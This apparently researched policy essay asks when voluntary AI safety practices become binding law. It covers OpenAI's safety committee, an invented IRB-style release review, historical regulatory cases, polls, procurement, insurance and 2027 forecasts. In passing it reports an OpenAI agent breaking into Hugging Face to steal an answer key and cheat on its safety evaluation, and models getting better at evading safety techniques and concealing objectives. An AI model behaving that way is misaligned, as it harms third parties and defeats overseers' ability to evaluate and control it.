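Kolter declined to tell Fortune (2025) whether the committee had ever held up a release. In May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Kolter testified that it had formally requested two delays and had caused others by asking for more information, and reported no resistance from the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the reorganisation, quotes the testimony.

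In September 2026 OpenAI also decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). A leading developer can evidently hold back a finished model, whoever inside the company made that decision.

The committee's independence and capacity are weaker than its powers. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had their own staff. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the for-profit company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment by campaigners. One of the two exceptions is the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined the board and the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry,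 including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

### Choices in designing a board

*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out five choices for a company: the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making process (including whether decisions are binding) and resources. The same choices are useful for comparing these four bodies.

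| | Stanford's panel | Google's council | DeepMind's council | OpenAI's committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Risks to society from proposed research | Advice on AI ethics | Review of research and releases | Oversight of safety and security |
| Legal structure | University panel | Outside advisers | Internal company body | Committee of the nonprofit's board |
| Members | Faculty | Outsiders chosen by Google | Senior staff | The nonprofit's directors |
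| Power to stop a project | Can advise the funder to refuse | None | Advises; the company's leaders decide | Can halt a release |
| Resources | Faculty time | Four planned meetings | Company staff | No known staff of its own |

A review board's strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another. OpenAI's committee can halt a release, but without staff it depends on the company to tell it when a halt is needed.

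A company may also avoid review altogether. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports testimony by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. She said Altman had wrongly told her that lawyers had cleared a new model to skip a different internal safety board. A drug maker that skipped an IRB could lose the use of its data, but an AI developer can sell an unreviewed model as easily as a reviewed one unless a law prevents it.

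### An invented model release under IRB-style review

Suppose a developer has trained a model that can write and run software for hours without help. The developer plans to start selling access on 1 March, but first needs approval from a board of nine members, five of them from outside the company.

The developer submits a written protocol describing the model's abilities, the tests used to assess them, the safeguards, the expected customers and the signs of trouble that staff will watch for. The board finds three problems. The testers gave the model few tools, so its low score for breaking into networks may understate what a customer could do with it. The developer wants to open the model to everyone on the first day. Nobody on duty at weekends has the authority to shut it down.

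The board asks for new tests with better tools, a first month restricted to 200 customers whose identities the developer has checked, and a manager on call who can cut off access. It approves the revised plan on 20 March. Two weeks later a customer finds a way around the safeguards. The developer reports it within a day, and the board suspends access until engineers have fixed the problem and tested the repair.

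So far the comparison with a drug trial works well. Approval comes before most people face any risk, and the limited first month resembles an early trial with few patients. The board can check the developer's conduct against the protocol. Suspension also works if the model runs on the developer's own computers.

The review delays the launch by 19 days. That is a minor drawback if the review prevents a serious attack, but a company whose rivals face no such board may not want to accept the delay.

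### Where the comparison breaks down

Patients can read about the risks of a trial and refuse to take part, but the people this model puts at risk haven't agreed to it. They include anyone whose bank or hospital a criminal might use the model to attack. Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests either. According to a letter to OpenAI from Iowa and other states (Iowa Attorney General, 2026), an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face to steal an answer key so that it could cheat on its own safety evaluation.

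SACHRP, the advisory committee on research protections that HHS closed in 2025, recommended that IRBs also try to reduce risks to people who are not research subjects. An AI board could do this and include members of the public, as biosafety committees do. But the public still wouldn't have agreed to the remaining risk, because a few members can't consent for millions of others. A legislature has a better claim to decide how much risk the public should bear, so it would make sense for the law to set the limits and the board to apply them.

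Deciding when to review a model is also harder than for a drug, because the developer's staff may have used the model for months before asking the board to approve its release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and release. A board could review a model at each of these stages, starting before training.

Earlier review might have caught warning signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach. Not For Private Gain reports that by 27 June OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed its cybersecurity tests. Either event would have given a board good reason to suspend the tests, but only if someone had informed the board.

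However, a model's abilities change during training, so it is hard to know in advance when to review them. If the board had to approve every new version, it would either slow down routine research or start approving versions without reading much about them. The company might also resist giving the board such a broad role. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California's and the EU's rules, largely covers models released to outsiders, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI's older, voluntary framework also covers internal use.

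A drug trial has a fixed protocol, but the developer in the example might update its model every few weeks and connect it to new tools, and its customers will use the model in ways nobody planned. The board could approve a range of conditions rather than a fixed protocol, and require a new review if the model reaches a certain test score or gains a power such as spending money.

These triggers are useful only if the developer knows what to do when a model reaches one. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had never updated its framework to specify safeguards for that level, so it was improvising them for a model it planned to release soon.

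Qualified reviewers are also hard to find. A large hospital can usually find a heart specialist who isn't involved in a particular heart study. Far fewer people can judge whether a developer has tested a frontier model properly, and many of them work or have worked for AI companies. Christiano, for example, once led a research team at OpenAI.

A board could get help from outside assessors with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, announced in November 2026. The pilot's protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Such assessors are a promising source of expertise that a part-time board lacks, but OpenAI runs the pilot voluntarily and could end it. If other developers hired the same few organisations, a flaw in one assessor's methods could affect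 safety decisions across the industry.

Secrecy makes review harder. IRBs also handle confidential documents, but AI developers have to protect dangerous information as well as trade secrets. A full account of how a model broke into a network, for example, could help someone else do it. OpenAI's pilot tries to address this with a secure workplace on its premises, a process for settling disputes and a waiting period before some findings become public. The wait gives engineers time to fix a weakness but leaves the public uninformed for longer. A board would need to see the full findings immediately, even if the public could not.

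Secrecy can also discourage employees from speaking to a board or its assessors. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to its Safety and Security Committee. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said that they had acted within the company's norms and that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations. The letter gives only their side, but the request is reasonable whatever the reasons for the dismissals, because employees need to know the rules to follow them.

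A protected way to report concerns directly to the board would help. The anonymous channels that California and Illinois require may be too slow, because the company could release the model before a warning reaches directors in the quarterly report.

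## Which conditions led to binding rules, and which of them hold for frontier AI

We can use five historical cases to test the six conditions that might turn a voluntary practice into a binding rule. No condition perfectly separated the cases that led to binding rules from those that did not. But some came much closer than others, and frontier AI already meets several of them.

| | Research ethics, 1953–81 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–82 | UN codes for multinationals | Chemicals after Bhopal | Garments after Rana Plaza |
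|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandal with victims | Yes: Brooklyn, then Tuskegee | No | Yes: Bhopal, during the talks | Yes | Yes |
| Government lever | Yes: grants and drug approval | Over grant holders only | No | Partly: an existing environmental regulator | No; unions and campaigners pressed the brands |
| Practice to copy | Yes: the NIH's committees | Yes: the Asilomar precautions | Not at first | Only a one-page Canadian statement | Yes: a draft agreement from 2012 |
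| Regulated wanted a rule | Partly: officials feared lawsuits | At first, to avoid a patchwork of local rules | Mostly no | They wanted a shared code, not a law | Some brands did |
| Weak or divided opposition in one jurisdiction | Yes, to local boards | Yes to the NIH's rules, no to the 1977 bills | No | One legislature, but an organised industry | Brands split between two schemes |
| Conduct outsiders can check | Paperwork yes, good judgment barely | Partly | Rarely | Emissions yes, management less so | Yes: fire doors and columns |
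| Result | Binding | Binding on grant holders, voluntary for most companies | Voluntary | Binding disclosure, voluntary safety code | Enforceable contract, later European laws |

### How well each condition fits the cases

Deaths are neither sufficient nor necessary for binding rules. The Bhopal leak killed thousands of people, but the chemical industry's safety code stayed voluntary and the UN talks on multinationals failed. When 112 workers died in the Tazreen fire in 2012, unions already had a draft safety agreement, but no further brands signed it until Rana Plaza collapsed five months later. The NIH, by contrast, made its recombinant DNA rules a condition of grants before anyone had found evidence of harm.

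Scandal led to binding rules much faster in drug regulation, which the table does not cover. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, describes the case in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*. In 1937 a badly prepared antibiotic called Elixir Sulfanilamide fatally poisoned more than 100 Americans, many of them children. A year later Congress gave the FDA the power to review drugs before companies could sell them. The agency's forerunner had been enforcing labelling rules since 1906, so Congress could extend the powers of an existing regulator.

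A disaster can lead to binding rules in a country even if the victims live elsewhere. The United States passed its 1962 drug amendments after thalidomide left at least 10,000 children with severe physical defects, even though an FDA reviewer had refused to approve the drug for the American market. The Bhopal gas leak in India also led to an American disclosure law.

Scandals seem to affect the timing of laws more than their content. After the Tuskegee scandal, a government panel recommended a national board, but Congress instead wrote into law the local boards that universities already had.

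Government leverage is the condition that best fits the cases. In both biology cases, the binding rules covered roughly those the government had leverage over. The NIH could bind the institutions it funded, and the FDA could bind anyone who wanted to sell a drug, but companies that did recombinant DNA work without federal money stayed outside the rules for decades. The UN had no leverage over multinationals and did not secure a binding code.

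Leverage isn't strictly necessary for binding rules, because the Bangladesh Accord and the French vigilance law did without it. Where leverage does exist, whoever has it must also want to use it. James Shannon, the NIH's director, could have left grantees alone in 1966, as an internal report had advised him to.

Most of the binding rules were easier to write because they followed an existing practice. An existing practice can also make a rule look unnecessary, as may have happened with recombinant DNA, since most companies were already following the NIH Guidelines voluntarily. Lawmakers can also write a rule without an industry model, as Congress did when it passed the American disclosure law of 1986 before the American chemical association had adopted its code.

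Companies' and researchers' interest in regulation depended heavily on what they expected to happen without it. American companies already faced a ban on bribery, so they wanted their foreign competitors to face one too. Biologists wanted a federal law in early 1977 because they feared strict local rules, but many lost interest after Cambridge passed a mild ordinance. An industry's support for a law may therefore disappear before the law passes.

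The effect of opposition is harder to judge. Disagreement among governments blocked the UN code, but the recombinant DNA bills failed in a single legislature with no foreign governments involved. Working within one jurisdiction clearly helps, as long as the opponents there are weak or divided.

Being able to check conduct seems to affect whether a rule works more than whether it passes. The government made ethics review compulsory without a reliable way to measure whether boards protect people. Repair deadlines in Bangladesh were much easier to enforce because an inspector could look at the fire door. Vague duties can also cause legal problems later. France's Constitutional Council struck down fines passed by parliament because the duties they enforced were too vague.

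### What five cases can and can't establish

Six conditions, each present or absent, make 64 possible combinations, and five cases can cover at most five of them, so no statistical method could separate the effects of the conditions. The entries in the table are also judgments, and reading "partly" as "yes" would change the pattern somewhat.

The cases aren't independent. The NIH wrote the recombinant DNA rules only ten years after it tied ethics review to grants, so the success of both may reflect the habits of one agency. European lawmakers took the due diligence steps from the UN Guiding Principles, which were a response to the failure of earlier UN texts.

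Historical accident is a serious rival explanation. If Shannon had followed the advice against NIH standards, a network of local boards might not have existed by 1974, and Congress might have been more open to a national one. If unions had not drafted their agreement in 2012, they could hardly have reissued it within two weeks of Rana Plaza, when brands were under the most pressure to sign.

The two explanations are partly compatible. Chance decided who ran the NIH and when a building collapsed, but Shannon still needed the power to withhold grants, and the unions still needed the text of an agreement. For AI, it is reasonable to treat the conditions as raising or lowering the odds of a binding rule, but they aren't good enough to predict when one will come.

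### Victims and public opinion in 2026

Frontier AI has had no equivalent of Tuskegee or Rana Plaza. The best-known victims of the 2026 agent incidents were organisations, such as Hugging Face. Individuals may have been harmed in other ways. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that people have used its models in ways that could lead to self-harm or violence. But the state laws on frontier AI deal with catastrophes, so those cases mostly support a different kind of law.

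The public wants more regulation anyway.

- In October 2026, 66 per cent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12 per cent wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans agreed.
- A Quinnipiac poll of 1,202 adults in late September found that 81 per cent put safety before innovation, as Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports. Nearly 80 per cent wanted to slow or stop AI development to understand the risks better.
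- In a Harris poll for Harvard, 74 per cent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). A July survey also found strong support in both parties for a federal agency and for government-designed tests, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations*.

People can support safety in a poll without giving anything up, so these figures probably overstate how much voters would sacrifice for it. Their priorities are a better guide. When Navigator Research asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, 21 per cent included AI, compared with 61 per cent for inflation and the cost of living. However, the figure for AI had been only 7 per cent the previous December. If it keeps rising at a similar rate, politicians will find it much harder to leave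 the issue to companies.

The polls are less clear about what kind of regulation people want. When Navigator Research asked respondents to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48 per cent chose independent experts, 33 per cent a new agency similar to the FDA and 21 per cent AI companies. The Harris result looks more favourable to an agency, but people often approve of a proposal presented alone and prefer something else when given a list.

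### Procurement, export controls and computing power

The federal government can pressure AI companies in several ways. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, explains that the company had refused to give the government permission to use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August a district court largely sided with the company, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court let the designation stand. Anthropic wants the full court to reconsider.

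The government used its purchasing power against a developer that wanted to keep restrictions on its own models, which is almost the reverse of what the NIH did in 1966. Officials could use that power to require an outside audit of any model an agency buys, but they currently have other aims.

Procurement also gives the government less leverage than research grants did, because few universities could afford to lose NIH funding. Anthropic reported about $16.3 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026, most of it after Trump told agencies to drop its products. A developer that can grow that large without federal customers could probably give up federal contracts rather than accept a condition it disliked.

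Export controls are more powerful, since in June they forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from public access. They let the government act within days without a new statute. But officials don't have to publish a safety standard first or treat every developer alike, so companies can't easily tell how to avoid similar restrictions.

Computing power may be the closest equivalent to a research grant, because training a frontier model requires a great deal of it. A government could make chip sales or data centre permits conditional on outside testing. State and local authorities could also use permits this way, and they would have public support for being strict, since 72 per cent of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll would oppose a new data centre in their community. But most of that opposition concerns matters such as electricity prices, and a town council is poorly placed to judge whether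 a model could help make weapons. A condition on new data centres would also do little about models that companies have already trained.

### Campaign money and developers' calls for regulation

The AI industry's campaign spending reflects its division over regulation. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees launched in August 2025, got much of its money from OpenAI's president and investors in the company. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network wants to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them. A rival network, Public First, supports tighter rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money go to elections.

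Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that, about 42 per cent, for or against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill, in one Democratic primary in New York City. Bores lost in June. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports his view that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

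The networks were much more cautious in the general election. They put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general election races. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and was holding $34 million in reserve. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI committees lost in November. Public First called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but it has an interest in saying so, and those candidates may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI.

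Bores's defeat may still discourage other legislators, since $21.3 million is a very large sum for one primary. But overall, the money looks less frightening than it did in the spring. Opposition to regulation is also less united than the chemical industry's was after Bhopal, because some of the largest developers are funding the side that supports regulation.

Several developers have asked for binding rules. OpenAI proposed a federal law in June, and Amodei wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases. The Associated Press poll report *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Fortune, 2026) adds that some leaders of frontier companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. These calls may be sincere, even when they come from companies racing each other.

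*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) mathematically models a race between two developers in which the first to finish takes the whole of a large prize. Precautions take time and money. A developer that skips them works faster by a factor *s*, but risks a disaster in which it loses everything.

Suppose two developers are competing, and skipping precautions makes a developer *s* = 1.5 times as fast. If the prize is large enough to outweigh the other costs, the two do better overall by both being careful once the chance of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, or about 33 per cent. But developers in the model copy whatever has worked best for others, so carelessness spreads unless the chance of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*), or about 78 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, competition leads developers to take a risk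 that they would be better off avoiding together.

A developer in that position can sincerely want a rule and still refuse to act alone. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its promise to pause.

Han and colleagues find that, in their model, letting developers choose whether to commit to safety and penalising those who commit and then cheat works better than a law that punishes all risk-taking. The penalty can come from the other developer or from an outside institution. A law against all risk-taking slows useful work for little benefit when the chance of disaster is low, and regulators may not know how high the risk is.

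This is a good argument for something like the Bangladesh Accord, which was voluntary to sign and enforceable afterwards. It offers less support for the White House accord, which has no penalty. The model also includes only the developers' gains and losses. If a disaster would mainly hurt other people, as an attack on a hospital would, developers will take more risk than the public should accept, and the case for binding those who refuse to sign is stronger.

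### Competition with China

President Trump argues that slowing down would give China an advantage, and 69 per cent of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll agreed that it was important to stay ahead of China. They were not asked to choose between beating China and safety, but the AP-NORC poll that Fortune published gives some indication of which matters more to the public. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while just under half said the same about competing with China.

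The argument resembles the fear that a country with strict labour laws will lose its factories. It is strongest against a long pause that only American companies observe, and much weaker against publishing a safety framework or hiring an auditor, which should hardly slow a company with billions of dollars in revenue. Prior approval falls somewhere in between, depending on whether reviewers take two weeks or a year.

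A rival can catch up faster by stealing a model than by training one. Rules that make developers protect their model weights could therefore help preserve an American lead, so competition with China is partly a reason for regulation.

### Lawsuits and insurers

Fear of lawsuits helped persuade the Public Health Service to require ethics review in 1966, and AI companies now have more reason to fear being sued. Anthropic warns in the prospectus for its planned stock market listing that customers may sue over what its agents do, and that its contractual limits on liability may not be "enforceable or adequate". Courts have not settled whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else.

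Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has rejected the idea that AI agents "break loose" by themselves, which suggests that he would hold the developer or the user responsible. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that the commission has sent it an investigative demand, that some of its promises to compensate others are uncapped, and that its insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

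Legal uncertainty of this kind can make a company want a clear rule, since compliance might help it show a court that it took reasonable care. But it may also lead a developer's lawyers, with the Bureau Veritas ruling in mind, to advise the company to promise as little as possible.

Insurers could in principle act as private regulators by refusing to cover developers that had not passed an audit, but so far many are withdrawing coverage instead. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses for excluding generative AI harm from commercial liability policies. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. An insurance lawyer told Jergler that more and more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the clauses.

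*Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November AI exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, and that most businesses had not checked whether they were still covered. John Doyle, CEO of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

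These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. Some may ask developers to promise compensation or provide evidence that a model is safe, which would give developers a commercial reason to accept audits. Insurers could also learn to price ordinary AI risks as they handle more claims. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes government measures to help a market for AI insurance develop.

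Private law is weakest for the catastrophes that frontier safety laws are meant to prevent. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover one. Insurers can't discipline a company over losses they won't cover, and courts can't make it pay more than it has.

### Practices to copy and conduct to check

Lawmakers can draw on many existing practices at AI companies when writing binding rules. For example, safety frameworks were voluntary in 2023 and are now compulsory for large developers in California. If the signatories of the White House accord hire their auditors by 31 December, lawmakers will be able to draw on auditing as well. They have much less to draw on for rules that require approval before release, because no leading developer has yet given an independent outside body a veto over its releases.

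Checking whether a model is safe is much harder than checking whether a company has published a framework or engaged an auditor, which is easy. According to Nolan, Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also warns that it could lose sight of some of its own operations as its models do more of its research. An outside inspector would face the same problem with less access, so a rule that depends on accurate tests could become harder to enforce as models improve.

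The condition that frontier AI most clearly meets is therefore existing practice. Some developers want a binding rule, but the industry is divided, and governments have strong leverage that they have rarely used for safety review. There has been no AI scandal on the scale of the Tuskegee syphilis study, and outsiders can check developers' paperwork much better than they can check the models. These conditions favour rules about disclosure and auditing over rules about which models a company may release.

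### Four forecasts for 2027

Four outcomes seem plausible, and they can overlap. For example, Congress might rely on developers' voluntary pledges while the states pass stricter laws. Many of the people associated with each outcome are arguing for it, which doesn't mean they expect it.

| Forecast | What should happen by the end of 2027 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges persist | No federal law on frontier AI safety; companies add to their pledges, and those that miss a deadline pay no penalty | Congress passes binding duties |
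| Disclosure laws spread | More states, or Congress, require published frameworks and incident reports; none requires approval before release | No new laws, or a federal override with nothing in its place |
| Private audit becomes compulsory | A second American legislature requires yearly outside audits; Illinois keeps its 2028 start date | Illinois delays or repeals its requirement, and no one copies it |
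| A government body approves releases | A state or Congress passes a law under which developers must wait for approval, and pays for staff to test models | Bills pass without such a power, or give officials only a power to step in |

### Pledges persist

Duball concluded after the September accord that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Londono welcomes that approach. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has his own bill for a "kill switch" that companies would control. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably also in the short session after them.

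The best argument for this forecast is that a federal law could fail in many ways. It would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, and the president prefers voluntary measures. Even supporters of a law disagree about its terms. In September, Maria Cantwell, the most senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, publicly raised concerns about the bipartisan talks (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*).

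Some companies have also built safety into their legal structure, which might help their pledges last. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the company's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company will generally be able to elect and remove a majority of the board. This structure gives directors more freedom to put safety before profit, but it doesn't oblige them to keep any particular promise.

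The forecast's main weakness is that companies tend to break pledges when keeping them becomes expensive. Anthropic warns in the same prospectus that delaying a release for more safety testing could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The forecast is a reasonable guess about Congress in 2027, but it is already wrong about the states.

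The deadlines in the White House accord offer an early test of whether voluntary pledges have much effect. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". If a company misses a deadline and the government does nothing, the pledges will have stayed in place but had little effect.

### Disclosure laws spread without prior approval

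California, New York and Illinois adopted frontier AI laws within about ten months of each other, and the laws share much of their text. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers already regard them as in effect a national standard. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in the U.S. House, would also require published frameworks. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action.

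This is probably the most likely of the four outcomes for 2027. The best argument for it is that such laws are easy to write and obey. Another state can copy the existing text, and a developer that already publishes a framework for California has little extra to do. The toxic-release law of 1986 similarly required chemical plants to report their emissions but did not limit them.

The main weakness of state disclosure laws is federal preemption. Congress could override them, but agreeing on a replacement is difficult, and groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the House draft. Opponents with different reasons can block the same bill, as happened with recombinant DNA in 1977. Disclosure might also fail to satisfy voters after another serious incident, and California's government is already proposing to go further.

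This forecast would gain support if a state attorney general sued a developer in 2027 for breaking its own framework. Without enforcement, the laws could spread widely but have little effect.

### Private audit becomes compulsory

In 2024, Anthropic expected that the law would eventually require third-party testing. Illinois has since made outside audits mandatory starting in 2028, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want licensed verifiers for the largest developers.

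The best argument is that the September accord has lowered the cost of such a law for its signatories. Once six companies are paying for auditors, they have a reason to want Microsoft, Amazon and smaller rivals to pay too. Audits also suit a public that trusts independent experts more than companies or a new agency, and a government can start them without first hiring hundreds of specialists.

The main weakness is a shortage of competent and independent auditors. California has until January 2028 to decide who is qualified to verify an AI system, so legislators in other states may prefer to wait. A law passed too early could produce audits that achieve as little as the chemical industry's seem to have, so the terms of any new law will matter more than the number of states that pass one. A law requiring someone other than the developer to choose and pay the auditor would be a much better sign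 than another copy of the Illinois text.

A second state could well pass an audit law in 2027. Few developers would have completed a mandatory US audit by then, so it will take longer to learn whether the audits are any good.

### A government body approves releases

Javorsky wants an AI agency, modelled on the FDA, that would require developers to show that a system is safe before they release it. Amodei has called for the government to be able to block or reverse dangerous releases. The Senate's draft bill would have let officials block certain models, which is weaker than making every developer wait for permission.

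The best argument for approval is that harm from a released model can be impossible to undo, especially if anyone can download the weights. Javorsky adds that approval can improve competition. Before 1938, a drug company that paid for careful tests was at a disadvantage to one that didn't, and mandatory review removed much of it. This should appeal to developers that say they can't slow down alone.

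Javorsky also acknowledges the FDA's faults. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell about eightyfold. Regulation is only one possible cause, but officials have a strong reason to be cautious, because the public blames them for approving a harmful drug and rarely for delaying a useful one. The cost of approval also makes small companies depend on large ones. An AI regulator could easily develop the same problems, and it would have to judge products that change every few weeks.

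The forecast's main weakness is that almost nothing is in place yet to make it come true. The government would need enough skilled testers, reliable tests and a president willing to sign the law. The outcome it predicts is therefore the least likely of the four in 2027, unless there is a disaster with many victims.

A disaster could change that quickly. Congress acted within a year of the elixir deaths of 1937. Lawmakers would also have the Senate draft and California's proposals to work from, much as the unions had their 2012 agreement when Rana Plaza collapsed.
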